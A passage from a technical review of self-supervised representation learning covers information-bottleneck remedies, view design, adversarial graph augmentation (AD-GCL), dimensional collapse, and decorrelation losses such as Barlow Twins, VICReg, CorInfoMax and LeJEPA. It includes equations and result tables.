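The scores also predicted errors in later tasks. Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the centre was increasingly predictive of the diagnosis. Encoders with higher median scores lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 on the main dataset. The correlation fell to 0.64 for test images from centres absent from training.

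Training on tissue slides did not always help. In a comparison by Grisi and colleagues, a DINOv2 model trained on ordinary photographs had a higher median score than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders.

These results provide little evidence about InfoNCE specifically, since most of the pathology encoders were trained with methods from the DINO family, which do not use it. One encoder tested by de Jong and colleagues was trained with MoCo v3, a contrastive method. A classifier using its representations identified the centre with 69.2% accuracy, well below the 99.3% for Phikon-v2, but identified the cancer type with only 48.6% accuracy.

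Contrastive training can also reduce the problem if the views are chosen well. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness* (2026) describes a small update to existing encoders, trained on matched images from different acquisitions. The update made the encoders more robust and improved performance on most downstream tasks.

### Attributing a weakness to the objective

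CLIP differs from a supervised ResNet-50 in training data and augmentations as well as loss, so its reliance on logos is not on its own evidence against InfoNCE. It is even weaker evidence against maximising mutual information, because InfoNCE only approximates that objective.

Wang and colleagues retrained the same CLIP model for one pass over about three million captioned images at two temperatures. At a temperature of 0.07, its average accuracy on 12 datasets fell from 61.82% to 57.90%, but at 0.01 it rose to 62.90%. Earlier work had attributed such losses to too few negatives, but both runs used the same batch size.

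Li, Koh and Du varied the architecture. They converted language models that accept images into CLIP-like encoders by fine-tuning them with a contrastive loss. The converted models still did better than CLIP on difficult visual tests when both were scored by cosine similarity. A contrastive loss therefore does not prevent a model from using fine visual detail.

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of training methods. It tests for traces of cameras and image processing in the representations of 47 encoders, including CLIP-type models, supervised models and self-supervised models such as DINOv2 and MoCo v3. Linear classifiers could identify the level of JPEG compression from the representations of CLIP-type models with more than 80% accuracy. The self-supervised models generally retained the least information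 about processing, and the supervised ones varied widely.

Ramos and colleagues also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the matching one from the other type of camera. One model was almost perfect when the wrong candidates also came from the other type, but its accuracy fell below 85% when they came from the same type as the given photograph.

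MoCo v3 and CLIP both use contrastive losses, so the loss alone is unlikely to explain why CLIP-type models retain more of these traces. Ramos and colleagues suspect that augmentation explains the difference. Self-supervised methods usually distort their images heavily, so the traces differ between views and do not help match them. CLIP-type models see images with little distortion. Captions seldom reveal how a photograph was compressed, so CLIP's training does not require the encoder to keep this information, but it does not force the encoder to discard it either.

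Ramos and colleagues checked this by training image-text models with and without strong augmentations, and found that the augmentations reduced the traces. They still do not consider the cause settled, because retraining the large models is expensive and their training data are often private.

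## Remedies that remove information: view design, bottlenecks and adversarial augmentation

Ramos and colleagues found that strong augmentations reduce the traces of cameras and image processing in a representation. Several remedies are designed to have this kind of effect, by keeping the information that a task needs and deleting or penalising the rest.

### The information bottleneck

In supervised learning this idea has an exact form, the *information bottleneck*, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999. As Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun present it, the encoder should produce a representation $T$ of the input $X$ that minimises

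$$I(X;T)-\beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where $Y$ is the target. Each bit of information about the input adds one to the cost, and each bit about the target takes $\beta$ off it.

Suppose the task is to name the species in the animal photographs, and $\beta=2$. An encoder that keeps the species, tint and watermark has a loss of 15.32 − 2 × 3.32 = 8.68, and one that gives every photograph the same output has a loss of zero. The best encoder keeps only the species, with a loss of 3.32 − 2 × 3.32 = −3.32. Under InfoMax, it ranks below the encoder that keeps everything.

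A smaller representation can reduce the number of labels needed later. A classifier that had to learn the species for each code separately would need 40,960 labelled examples, one for each combination of species, tint and watermark, or ten if the encoder kept only the species. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun cite a result that $M$ bits of compression are equivalent to having $2^M$ times as many training examples. For the 12 bits of tint and watermark, that factor is 4,096, the same as the ratio of 40,960 to ten. They also cite work on deep linear networks in which compression was not necessary for good performance on new data.

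Nobody knows $Y$ during self-supervised training, which makes it hard to choose what information to remove. Federici and colleagues prove that if one representation contains less information about the input than another, some target exists for which the less informative one is useless and the more informative one is not. They construct this target by taking a variable that is independent of the less informative representation but, together with it, determines the input. For an encoder that drops only the tint, the tint is such a target. The target may have no practical interest, but the theorem means that any method that deletes information without labels has to assume something about later tasks.

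### Views that share less

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, put the assumption into the choice of views. Their *InfoMin* principle is to choose views that share as little as possible while each still contains everything the input reveals about the task:

$$\min_{V_1,V_2} I(V_1;V_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(V_1;Y)=I(V_2;Y)=I(X;Y).$$

They prove that contrastive learning on such views gives an optimal representation for the task if the encoders are minimal sufficient. The best views for naming species share 3.32 bits. If the views share less, the representation must lack some information about the species. If they share more, the representation also contains nuisance information, which can make a classifier less accurate on new data. Accuracy should therefore rise to a peak and then fall as the shared information increases.

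This curve is an upper limit on accuracy. Two views that share only the watermark have 8 bits in common but are useless for naming species, so the amount of shared information alone does not determine how good the views are.

In one experiment to find the peak, Tian and colleagues used two patches of the same photograph as views, each 64 pixels wide. As they increased the offset between the patches from 64 to 384 pixels in each direction, linear-evaluation accuracy on STL-10 and CIFAR-10 rose until the offset reached 128 pixels, then fell. They found similar peaks on ImageNet when they varied the strength of the colour distortion and the smallest crop allowed. When they instead divided the colour channels between the views, accuracy kept rising as the shared information fell.

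In these experiments, Tian and colleagues measured shared information with the InfoNCE estimate. They note that the estimate depends on the network, so they changed only the views within each comparison. The estimate reflects how easily trained encoders can match the views, and it has a low upper bound. The curves are therefore good evidence that a matching task of intermediate difficulty works best, but weaker evidence about how many bits the views share.

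The principle also led to a stronger set of augmentations. A standard-size ResNet-50 trained with them reached 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet after 800 passes through the data, against 69.3% for SimCLR after 1,000. SimCLR reached 76.5% with a much wider network. The new set added several alterations at once, including jigsaw-style shuffling of image pieces, so the result does not show that lower mutual information caused the gain.

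### The best views depend on the task

For a more controlled test, Tian and colleagues created the Colorful-Moving-MNIST images that Li and colleagues later used. The first view was a short video of a digit moving across a photograph. The second was a single image, and the experimenters chose whether it shared the digit, its position or the background with the video. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear model for each of three tasks:

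| What the views share | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
| digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| digit and background | 88.2 | 53.9 | 16.3 |
| all three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |
| network trained on labels | 3.4 | 45.3 | 0.93 |

Guessing gives an error of about 90% on both the digit and background tasks. The best views for each task were therefore nearly useless for at least one other task. Views that shared everything produced an encoder that was good only for the background.

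When the views shared the background as well as the digit, the digit error rose from 16.8% to 88.2%. The InfoMin proposition cannot explain this rise, because it assumes sufficient encoders, which would have kept both the digit and the background. Instead, the encoder learned the background at the expense of the digit, a case of feature suppression. Removing the background from the shared information helped because it removed this shortcut, which is a larger benefit than the proposition implies.

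Designing views by hand requires knowing which features matter, so Tian and colleagues also tried to learn the views. A network $g$ recolours each pixel by an invertible map. One of the resulting channels becomes the first view, and the other two become the second. Two encoders try to match the views while $g$ tries to make them hard to match:

$$\min_g\ \max_{f_1,f_2}\ I_{\mathrm{NCE}}\big(g(X)_1;\,g(X)_{2:3}\big).$$

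Without labels, this worked poorly. Starting from red, green and blue channels, it raised accuracy on STL-10 only from 81.5% to 82.4%. Starting from a colour space that separates brightness from colour, it lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 84.3%. Runs with identical settings varied widely, and in most cases the views ended up sharing too little information. Tian and colleagues suspect that this was because $g$ had no information about the task. When they used 5,000 labelled images to make each view keep the class, accuracy rose to 86.0% and 87.0% respectively, but the method was no longer fully self-supervised.

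### The multi-view information bottleneck

Federici and colleagues take the views as given and penalise the encoder instead. Their method relies on splitting the information in a representation into two parts. Since $Z_1$ depends on $X_2$ only through $X_1$, adding $X_2$ to $X_1$ reveals nothing more about $Z_1$, so

$$I(X_1;Z_1)=I(X_1,X_2;Z_1).$$

Applying the chain rule to the right-hand side, starting with $X_2$, gives

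$$I(X_1;Z_1)=I(Z_1;X_2)+I(X_1;Z_1\mid X_2).$$

The first term is the information in the representation that the other view also contains. The second, which the method penalises, is the information found only in the first view. If an encoder of the front photographs keeps the class, tint, watermark and tag, the first term is 15.32 bits and the second is the tag's two bits.

The penalty is safe if $I(X_1;Y\mid X_2)=0$, the multi-view assumption with $\varepsilon=0$, because information found in only one view is then irrelevant to the task. It is unsafe if the task is to read the tag. In either case, the penalty does not apply to the 12 bits of tint and watermark. If the two views are identical, neither contains view-specific information and the method reduces to InfoMax. If the views share only the label, the method matches the supervised information bottleneck.

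Computing the second term exactly would require the distribution of $Z_1$ given only the other view, which is unknown. Federici and colleagues use encoders that output a Gaussian distribution over representations rather than a single vector, and replace the unknown distribution with the second encoder's output. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two encoders' distributions is an upper bound on $I(X_1;Z_1\mid X_2)$. Applying the bound in both directions gives the loss

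$$-I(Z_1;Z_2)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{SKL}}\big(p(z\mid x_1)\,\|\,p(z\mid x_2)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{SKL}}$ is the average of the divergences in the two directions. The penalty is zero only when both views of an example give the same distribution, so it resembles the alignment term that Wang and Isola found in InfoNCE.

### Results with few labels and with many

Federici and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, using two randomly distorted copies of each image as the views. They trained encoders without labels, estimated how much information the representations contained, and then trained linear classifiers with either one labelled image per digit or all 60,000 labels.

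| Method | Information about the image (nats) | Information about the digit (nats) | Accuracy with 10 labels (%) | Accuracy with 60,000 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | 13.7 | 2.2 | 35.0 | 78.2 |
| multi-view InfoMax | 11.1 | 2.3 | 54.0 | 95.9 |
| variational autoencoder, moderate compression | 7.5 | 2.0 | 55.9 | 96.0 |
| variational autoencoder, strong compression | 3.0 | 1.0 | 43.8 | 87.2 |
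| multi-view bottleneck | 2.4 | 2.1 | 97.1 | 97.8 |

Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 2.3 nats, so the bottleneck encoder kept little information beyond the digit's identity. Its representations formed roughly ten separate clusters, and one label for each was enough. The strongly compressed autoencoder kept a similar amount of information in total but lost more than half the information about the digit, because its penalty applies to all information alike and it has no second view to help determine which details can be dropped.

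The result is better than the theory predicts. Two distorted copies of a handwritten seven probably both show whether it has a crossbar, so they share more than the digit's identity, and a minimal sufficient representation would keep the crossbar. An encoder that keeps only 2.4 nats has probably discarded some shared information too, perhaps because the loss penalises an upper bound on the view-specific information rather than the information itself. The figures in the table come from an estimator based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With InfoNCE instead, the bottleneck encoder kept 4.6 nats and its accuracy with ten labels fell to 81.8%.

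On MIR-Flickr, a collection of photographs with tags written by users, the two views were a photograph's features and its tags. Strong compression greatly improved accuracy when few labels were available but slightly reduced it when all of them were. Federici and colleagues attribute the loss to tags that leave out part of a photograph's topic. For example, one photograph labelled as showing clouds and sky had tags about colours, a town centre and a building. Penalising information missing from the tags discourages the encoder from keeping information about the sky.

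The method also improved on earlier work at finding photographs that match a sketch, with a mean average precision of 0.856 against the previous best of 0.810. But each training pair was a photograph and a sketch picked at random from the same class, so the class labels determined what the views shared.

### Adversarial augmentation of graphs

Choosing views is harder for graphs than for photographs. Recolouring a photograph seldom changes what it shows, but removing one bond from a molecule can turn it into a different substance. *Graph Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) applied the bottleneck to graph networks and made them more robust to deliberate changes in the graph, but it needs labels for $Y$. The contrastive method GraphCL selects its augmentations by trying many combinations and evaluating them on later tasks.

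Suresh and colleagues wanted to avoid both requirements. Their method, *AD-GCL*, trains an encoder $f$ against an augmentation $T$ that removes as much information as it can:

$$\min_{T}\ \max_{f}\ I\big(f(G);f(t(G))\big),$$

where $G$ is a graph and $t(G)$ is a version of it altered by $T$. The method has the same min–max form as the label-free experiment on colour channels, but it adds a limit on how much the augmentation may remove. In the version they tested, the augmentation deletes edges, and a training step works as follows.

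1. A second graph network, the augmenter, reads the graph and calculates a probability of deletion for each edge from the representations of the two nodes it joins.
2. The method samples a thinned graph from these probabilities. It uses a continuous approximation of "keep" and "delete", so that gradients can reach the augmenter.
3. The encoder represents the original and the thinned graphs, and InfoNCE measures how well they match across the batch.
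4. The encoder's weights change to raise the estimate, and the augmenter's weights change to lower it.

An unrestricted augmenter could delete every edge. Suresh and colleagues therefore add a penalty to its objective, a weight $\lambda$ times the average proportion of edges it deletes. The augmenter ended up deleting about 80% of the edges with $\lambda=0.1$ and fewer than 10% with $\lambda=10$.

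### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Suresh and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns the optimal encoder $f^*$ and augmentation $T^*$. It assumes that the encoder can distinguish as many graphs as the Weisfeiler–Leman test, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart that fails on some pairs. If graphs that fail the test count as the same graph, the first part states that

$$I\big(f^*(t^*(G));G\mid Y\big)\ \le\ \min_{T} I\big(t(G);G\big)-I\big(t^*(G);Y\big).$$

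The left-hand side is the nuisance information in the representation of the thinned graph. Suppose the most destructive augmentation allowed leaves 5 bits of information about the original graph, one of which is about the label. The representation of the thinned graph then contains at most 4 bits of nuisance information.

The second part gives a lower bound on the useful information:

$$I\big(f^*(G);Y\big)\ \ge\ I\big(t^*(G);Y\big).$$

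If the thinned graph still reveals one bit about the label, the representation of the original graph contains at least one bit about it.

Neither part ensures that the thinned graph contains any information about the label. The penalty limits the number of deleted edges but not the loss of useful information, and a molecule's activity may depend on a few bonds. Suresh and colleagues argue that deleting a few edges usually leaves the important substructures intact, but this is an assumption about the task.

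The first part also applies only to the thinned graph, whereas later tasks use the representation of the original. An encoder that gives every distinguishable graph its own representation loses no information, so it reaches the inner maximum under any augmentation. It is therefore one of the optimal encoders, yet its representation of the original graph keeps all the nuisance information. If AD-GCL removes nuisance information from the final representation, this must be due to the limits of the network and its training, as with the other objectives based on mutual information.

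### Results on molecules and social networks

The table shows linear-evaluation results for AD-GCL with $\lambda$ fixed at 5, on some of the datasets that Suresh and colleagues used. The first three rows are molecule datasets, scored so that random guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. The other rows show percentage accuracy.

| Dataset | Untrained network | GraphCL | Random edge deletion | AD-GCL |
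|---|---|---|---|---|
| molclintox | 72.3 | 74.9 | 73.3 | 80.8 |
| molbace | 75.1 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| moltox21 | 71.5 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Reddit discussions (RDT-B) | 59.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.5 |
| NCI1 | 63.0 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 69.7 |
| PROTEINS | 69.0 | 72.9 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| DD | 74.2 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 74.5 |

AD-GCL's largest gain among the classification tasks was on molclintox, although scores there varied by about four points between runs. On molbace, where the untrained network beat GraphCL, AD-GCL was only 1.3 points ahead of the untrained network. On moltox21, AD-GCL did slightly worse than the untrained network.

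Random deletion removed edges at the same overall rate as AD-GCL, so comparing the two isolates the benefit of choosing which edges to delete. This benefit was less than one point on six of the nine datasets outside the molecule benchmark, and there was none on DD. AD-GCL did better with a tuned $\lambda$, reaching 72.9 on moltox21, but the tuning used labels from the later task.

Suresh and colleagues also trained encoders on two million molecules and fine-tuned them on other datasets. AD-GCL came first on three of the eight molecule tasks and on a separate protein task, but fifth on the molecule tasks MUV and ToxCast. On ToxCast it scored 63.1, against 63.4 for a network with no pretraining. Some of the methods ahead of it used pretraining tasks designed with knowledge of chemistry.

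It is unclear whether the gains come from removing information. In the classification tasks that Suresh and colleagues analysed, the augmenter deleted almost no edges by the end of training when $\lambda$ was 5 or more, including at the setting in the table. AD-GCL still did better than ordinary contrastive learning with a low rate of random deletion. They suspect the benefit arises earlier in training, when the augmenter tries deleting different edges and the encoder learns which ones matter. They did not measure the nuisance information in the trained representations, so this explanation is untested.

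### Later graph methods

*GIMM* (2023) argues that AD-GCL and two similar methods, JOAO and AutoGCL, can remove too much information. It replaces min–max training with max–min training, which is intended to reduce nuisance information while preserving what is useful. Training still uses no information about the task, so changing the order of the min and max steps cannot by itself identify which information is useful.

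One successor has a stronger reason to consider its target a nuisance. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning*, study attacks in which somebody alters a graph to mislead a model, such as fake accounts that promote a product. Let $S$ be the original graph, $S'$ the altered one and $Z'$ its representation. They apply the same decomposition as Federici and colleagues,

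$$I(S';Z')=I(S;Z')+I(S';Z'\mid S),$$

and penalise the second term, which is information about the attacker's changes. Plain InfoMax on the altered graph would reward an encoder for keeping them. During training, the method simulates attacks by changing the features of the nodes in the most damaging direction. It leaves the edges alone because searching over possible changes to them is too expensive.

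In *Contrastive Graph Representation Learning with Adversarial Cross-view Reconstruction and Information Bottleneck*, Shou, Lan and Cao (2024) combine learned deletion of nodes and edges with a bottleneck. They train the view generator together with a node classifier, so the labels determine what to keep. This avoids the problem of the unknown task, but the method is no longer fully self-supervised.

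### Deleting what a later task needs

The main objection to these remedies is that a general-purpose encoder has many later tasks, and information that is a nuisance for one may be essential for another. In the experiment with moving digits, for example, views that shared only the background left the encoder almost unable to identify digits. Conversely, in the SimCLR experiments by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, rewarding the encoder for retaining more of its input improved its performance on datasets it was not trained on.

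Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun conclude that the right objective depends on whether the multi-view assumption holds. The encoder should keep as little information as possible beyond what the views share if the assumption holds, but as much information about its input as possible if it fails, because there is then no way to know which view-specific details matter. They expect the assumption to become less relevant as developers train single models as the basis for many tasks.

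Some research makes the assumption more explicit. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun describe work by Dubois and colleagues (2021) on the fewest bits an encoder needs to do well on every task whose answer the augmentations leave unchanged. If the augmentations randomise an image's tint, the encoder can drop the tint, and users know that the encoder is unsuited to tasks that depend on colour. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun also describe work by Kahana and Hoshen (2022) in which labels specify what to remove. For example, an encoder of face images might use identity labels to learn a representation of pose that excludes identity. This requires labels for the information being removed, but not for later tasks.

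### Compression without a penalty

A separate dispute is whether an explicit penalty is needed at all. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun argue that contrastive training already compresses. They split the objective into two entropies:

$$I(Z_1;Z_2)=H(Z_1)-H(Z_1\mid Z_2).$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z_1 \mid Z_2)$ is at most the average logarithmic loss of any model that predicts $Z_1$ from $Z_2$. Training can therefore raise a lower bound on the mutual information by reducing that loss while keeping $H(Z_1)$ high. In supervised learning the target is fixed, but here the network also produces the target, so it can reduce the loss by leaving out of $Z_1$ the details that $Z_2$ does not reveal. Keeping $H(Z_1)$ high prevents the network from reducing the representation to a constant.

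The exact objective provides no incentive to drop the tag. If the encoder of the front photographs adds the tag, $H(Z_1)$ and $H(Z_1\mid Z_2)$ both rise by two bits, so their difference stays the same. Any incentive to drop it has to come from the predictor or critic. Cosine similarity provides one because encoding the tag makes the front photograph's vector less similar to its partner's. A flexible critic can learn to ignore the tag, so keeping it carries no penalty.

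The experiments fit this account. SimCLR uses cosine similarity, and when Wang and colleagues added penalties on view-specific information to it, accuracy hardly changed. Federici and colleagues used a critic with two hidden layers, and their multi-view InfoMax encoder kept 11.1 nats of information without the penalty and 2.4 nats with it. When they corrupted more of the pixels, so that the views shared less, the unpenalised encoder kept about the same amount of information, while the penalised one discarded more. The studies differ in data and networks as well as critics, so a direct test would have to vary the critic alone.

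If SimCLR needs no penalty because it already compresses implicitly, it carries the same risk as a penalty would, since the encoder loses the tag either way. Whether compression is worth that risk depends partly on the number of labels. On MNIST, the bottleneck's advantage over multi-view InfoMax was 43 points with ten labels and two points with 60,000. With plenty of labels, a classifier can learn to ignore nuisance information, but it cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded.

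## Remedies that constrain the shape of the representation: priors, decorrelation and distance-based measures

The remedies in the previous section are meant to control which information an encoder keeps. Another family constrains how the output vectors spread out in space, regardless of what the information is about. Exact mutual information does not constrain this, because a vector that repeats one number 128 times can score as well as an organised code.

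### Dimensional collapse

A network's outputs can span fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. If the outputs have three coordinates and the third always equals the sum of the other two, for example, they all lie on a plane. Researchers call this *dimensional collapse*, to distinguish it from complete collapse, in which every input gets the same vector. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes it as redundancy between the dimensions of a representation.

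Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, looked for dimensional collapse in a SimCLR model they trained on ImageNet. They computed the covariance matrix of the projection head's 128-dimensional outputs. The singular values of this matrix are the variances of the outputs along a set of perpendicular directions. Several were practically zero, even though the negative pairs in the loss push the outputs for different images apart.

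The *participation ratio* summarises these variances $\lambda_k$ as an effective number of dimensions:

$$\frac{(\sum_k\lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

Two directions with equal variances give a participation ratio of 2, while variances of 3 and 1 give (3 + 1)²/(3² + 1²) = 1.6. According to the *Cookbook*, some studies found that measures of collapse predict performance on later tasks well without using labels. A low-rank representation can still hold a lot of information, since a single real number can encode all 40,960 combinations in the animal example, but it leaves a linear classifier with few numbers to combine.

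Jing and colleagues derived two causes from linear networks. One is strong augmentation. For a single layer $z=Wx$ trained with InfoNCE in very small steps, the weights change according to

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=W(\Sigma_0-\Sigma_1),$$

where $\Sigma_0$ measures how much different images vary and $\Sigma_1$ how much views of the same image vary, both weighted by the current softmax probabilities. Along a direction in which the views vary more than the images, the weights shrink towards zero. The proof treats the bracket as constant, although it changes during training. This kind of collapse can be useful, because it is one way in which colour distortion could make an encoder drop colour.

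The other cause appears with two or more layers, even when augmentation is mild. The layers of a two-layer linear network gradually align, after which the strengths $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ with which they transmit a given direction follow

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt}=c\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2,\qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt}=c\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2,$$

where $c$ is positive and depends on the data. If both strengths start at 0.2, they grow eight times as fast as if they had started at 0.1. Weak directions therefore fall further behind, and in simulations the weakest stayed far below the rest.

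The projection head protects the representation kept after training from collapse. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without a head, the 2,048-dimensional representation collapsed, and accuracy on ImageNet was 51.5%, against 66.5% with a two-layer head. Their method, DirectCLR, has no head and applies InfoNCE to only part of the representation vector. It reached 62.7%, better than a trainable linear head (61.1%) but worse than the two-layer one. They acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear head prevents collapse.

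### Matching a prior distribution

Deep InfoMax already included a remedy, the term that pulls representations towards a chosen *prior* distribution, such as the uniform distribution over a cube. A second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to distinguish the outputs of the encoder $g$ from points drawn from the prior, while the encoder learns to make this impossible:

$$\min_g\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{prior}}[\log D(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1-D(g(x)))].$$

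With an ideal discriminator, the adversarial loss reaches its minimum only when the distribution of the encoder's outputs is identical to the prior. An encoder that outputs the same number in two coordinates cannot match a uniform prior on the square, because all its outputs lie on the diagonal.

Mutual information partly justifies this term. Bell and Sejnowski showed that, for an encoder without noise, maximising the mutual information between input and output amounts to maximising the entropy of the output. If the outputs are confined to a cube, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy. The same argument justifies other priors only under other restrictions on the outputs.

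Chen, Luo and Li, whose experiments with planted digits and random bits came up earlier, also built a family of losses of the form

$$\text{alignment}+\lambda\times\text{distance to the prior}.$$

Matching the representation to a spread-out prior while aligning the views is analogous to maximising $I(Z_1;Z_2)=H(Z_1)-H(Z_1\mid Z_2)$. Matching the prior keeps $H(Z_1)$ high, and aligning the views lowers $H(Z_1\mid Z_2)$. The analogy is inexact because neither the prior-matching term nor the alignment term equals the corresponding entropy.

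They used the *sliced Wasserstein distance* instead of a discriminator. It projects the outputs and a sample from the prior onto random directions, sorts each set of projected values and compares the sorted lists. After 800 passes through ImageNet with a three-layer head and batches of 2,048, accuracy was 70.9% with a uniform sphere as the prior and 71.1% with either a uniform cube or a normal distribution, so the choice of prior hardly mattered on this benchmark. The standard contrastive loss reached 71.3%.

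### Barlow Twins and VICReg

Decorrelation asks for less than a full match to a prior, because it constrains only variances and covariances. Barlow Twins, which Zbontar and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies Barlow's idea of reducing redundancy to the coordinates of a representation. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, over a batch, between coordinate $i$ of one view's output and coordinate $j$ of the other's. The loss is

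$$\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^2.$$

The first sum is zero when each coordinate has the same standardised value for both views. The second penalises coordinates that predict one another.

VICReg, by Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, separates the requirements into three terms. In a slightly adapted version of the notation that Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun use, with $N$ examples, $K$ coordinates and covariance matrix $C$, the loss is

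$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\Big[\alpha\max\big(0,\,s-\sqrt{C_{kk}+\epsilon}\big)+\beta\sum_{k'\neq k}C_{kk'}^2\Big]+\frac{\mu}{N}\sum_i\|z_i-z_i'\|^2.$$

The variance term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises any coordinate whose standard deviation falls below $s$, which rules out a constant output. The covariance term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises duplication. The invariance term, weighted by $\mu$, draws the two views of each example together.

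Both losses have a connection to mutual information if the outputs are Gaussian. The entropy of a Gaussian vector is

$$H(Z)=\tfrac12\log\big((2\pi e)^K\det C\big),$$

and the determinant of a covariance matrix is at most the product of the variances, with equality only when all covariances are zero. For given variances, removing correlations therefore maximises the entropy. Without the Gaussian assumption, the formula gives only an upper limit on the entropy. Raising an upper limit does not guarantee that the entropy itself rises. Sabby and colleagues reached a loss close to that of Barlow Twins by another route, from the Donsker–Varadhan bound, but they also needed an approximation.

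### A dependence that decorrelation misses

Suppose the first coordinate, $z_1$, takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and both views of an example always give the same output. If the second coordinate copies the first, their correlation is one, so Barlow Twins adds a penalty of $2\lambda$ and VICReg's covariance term is positive.

Now let the second coordinate be the square of the first minus its mean, $z_2=z_1^2-2$:

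| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_1 z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −4 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

The products sum to zero and both coordinates have a mean of zero, so the covariance is zero and neither method penalises the pair. Yet $z_1$ determines $z_2$ completely, so the mutual information between them is 1.52 bits, the full entropy of $z_2$.

This kind of duplication may be useful. A linear classifier that receives only $z_1$ cannot separate the extreme values from the middle ones, but it can if it also receives $z_2$. Decorrelation removes the repetition that a linear classifier could not have used.

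### Maximising a determinant

Ozsoy, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning with an Information Maximization Criterion*, made the determinant itself part of the objective. Their method, CorInfoMax, starts from an information measure that uses only covariances:

$$I_{LD}=\tfrac14\big[\log\det R_1+\log\det R_2-\log\det R_{1\mid2}-\log\det R_{2\mid1}\big].$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the covariance matrices of the two views' outputs. $R_{1\mid2}$ is the covariance of the error in the best linear prediction of the first output from the second, and $R_{2\mid1}$ is the same with the outputs swapped. A small constant $\varepsilon$ added to the diagonal of each matrix keeps the logarithms finite. For Gaussian outputs and $\varepsilon=0$, the measure equals mutual information.

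Log-determinant mutual information measures only linear dependence, so unlike Shannon mutual information, it can change when an encoder applies a nonlinear invertible transformation to its output. Ozsoy and colleagues consider the focus on linear dependence an advantage because it should suit a linear classifier better.

They then simplified the measure in two steps. A first-order approximation turns the last two terms into prediction errors divided by $\varepsilon$, and fixing the predictor so that it simply copies the other view's output turns those errors into distances. The result to maximise is

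$$\log\det(R_1+\varepsilon I)+\log\det(R_2+\varepsilon I)-\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\|Z_1-Z_2\|^2.$$

The approximation is accurate only if the prediction errors are small compared with $\varepsilon$, which was $10^{-8}$ in the experiments. Ozsoy and colleagues also tuned the weight of the last term separately. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 512, they used 250, whereas the derivation gives about 390,000 after division by the batch size. The loss they minimised is therefore only loosely related to the information measure.

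The determinant penalises exact copies heavily. Two independent coordinates with variance one have a log-determinant of zero, while two identical ones have a log-determinant of about $\ln(2\times10^{-8})=-17.7$. The pair $z_1$ and $z_1^2-2$, rescaled to variance one, also has a log-determinant of zero, even though the second coordinate is a function of the first.

In linear evaluation, the covariance-based methods performed similarly. Most of the comparison scores come from earlier papers.

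| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 66.83 | 66.5 |
| BYOL | 70.46 | 69.3 |
| VICReg | 68.54 | 68.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 70.90 | 68.7 |
| CorInfoMax | 71.61 | 69.08 |

When Ozsoy and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders with 10% of the ImageNet labels, CorInfoMax reached 64.36% and VICReg 62.16%. With 1% of the labels, the two were almost equal, at 44.89% and 44.75%.

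### Gaussian outputs

Uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on one another unless they are jointly Gaussian. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) proposes training the outputs to follow an *isotropic* Gaussian distribution, which has the same variance in every direction. Its loss combines the squared distance between views with a regulariser called SIGReg.

SIGReg projects the $N$ outputs in a batch onto random directions. For each direction $a$, it compares the projected values with a standard Gaussian by computing

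$$T(a)=N\int\Big|\frac1N\sum_{n}e^{\,it\,a\cdot z_n}-e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2w(t)\,dt,$$

and it averages the result over the directions. The sum is the sample's *characteristic function*, a transform that determines a distribution completely, $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of the Gaussian, and $w(t)$ is a weight. If every possible projection is a standard Gaussian, the whole distribution is an isotropic Gaussian.

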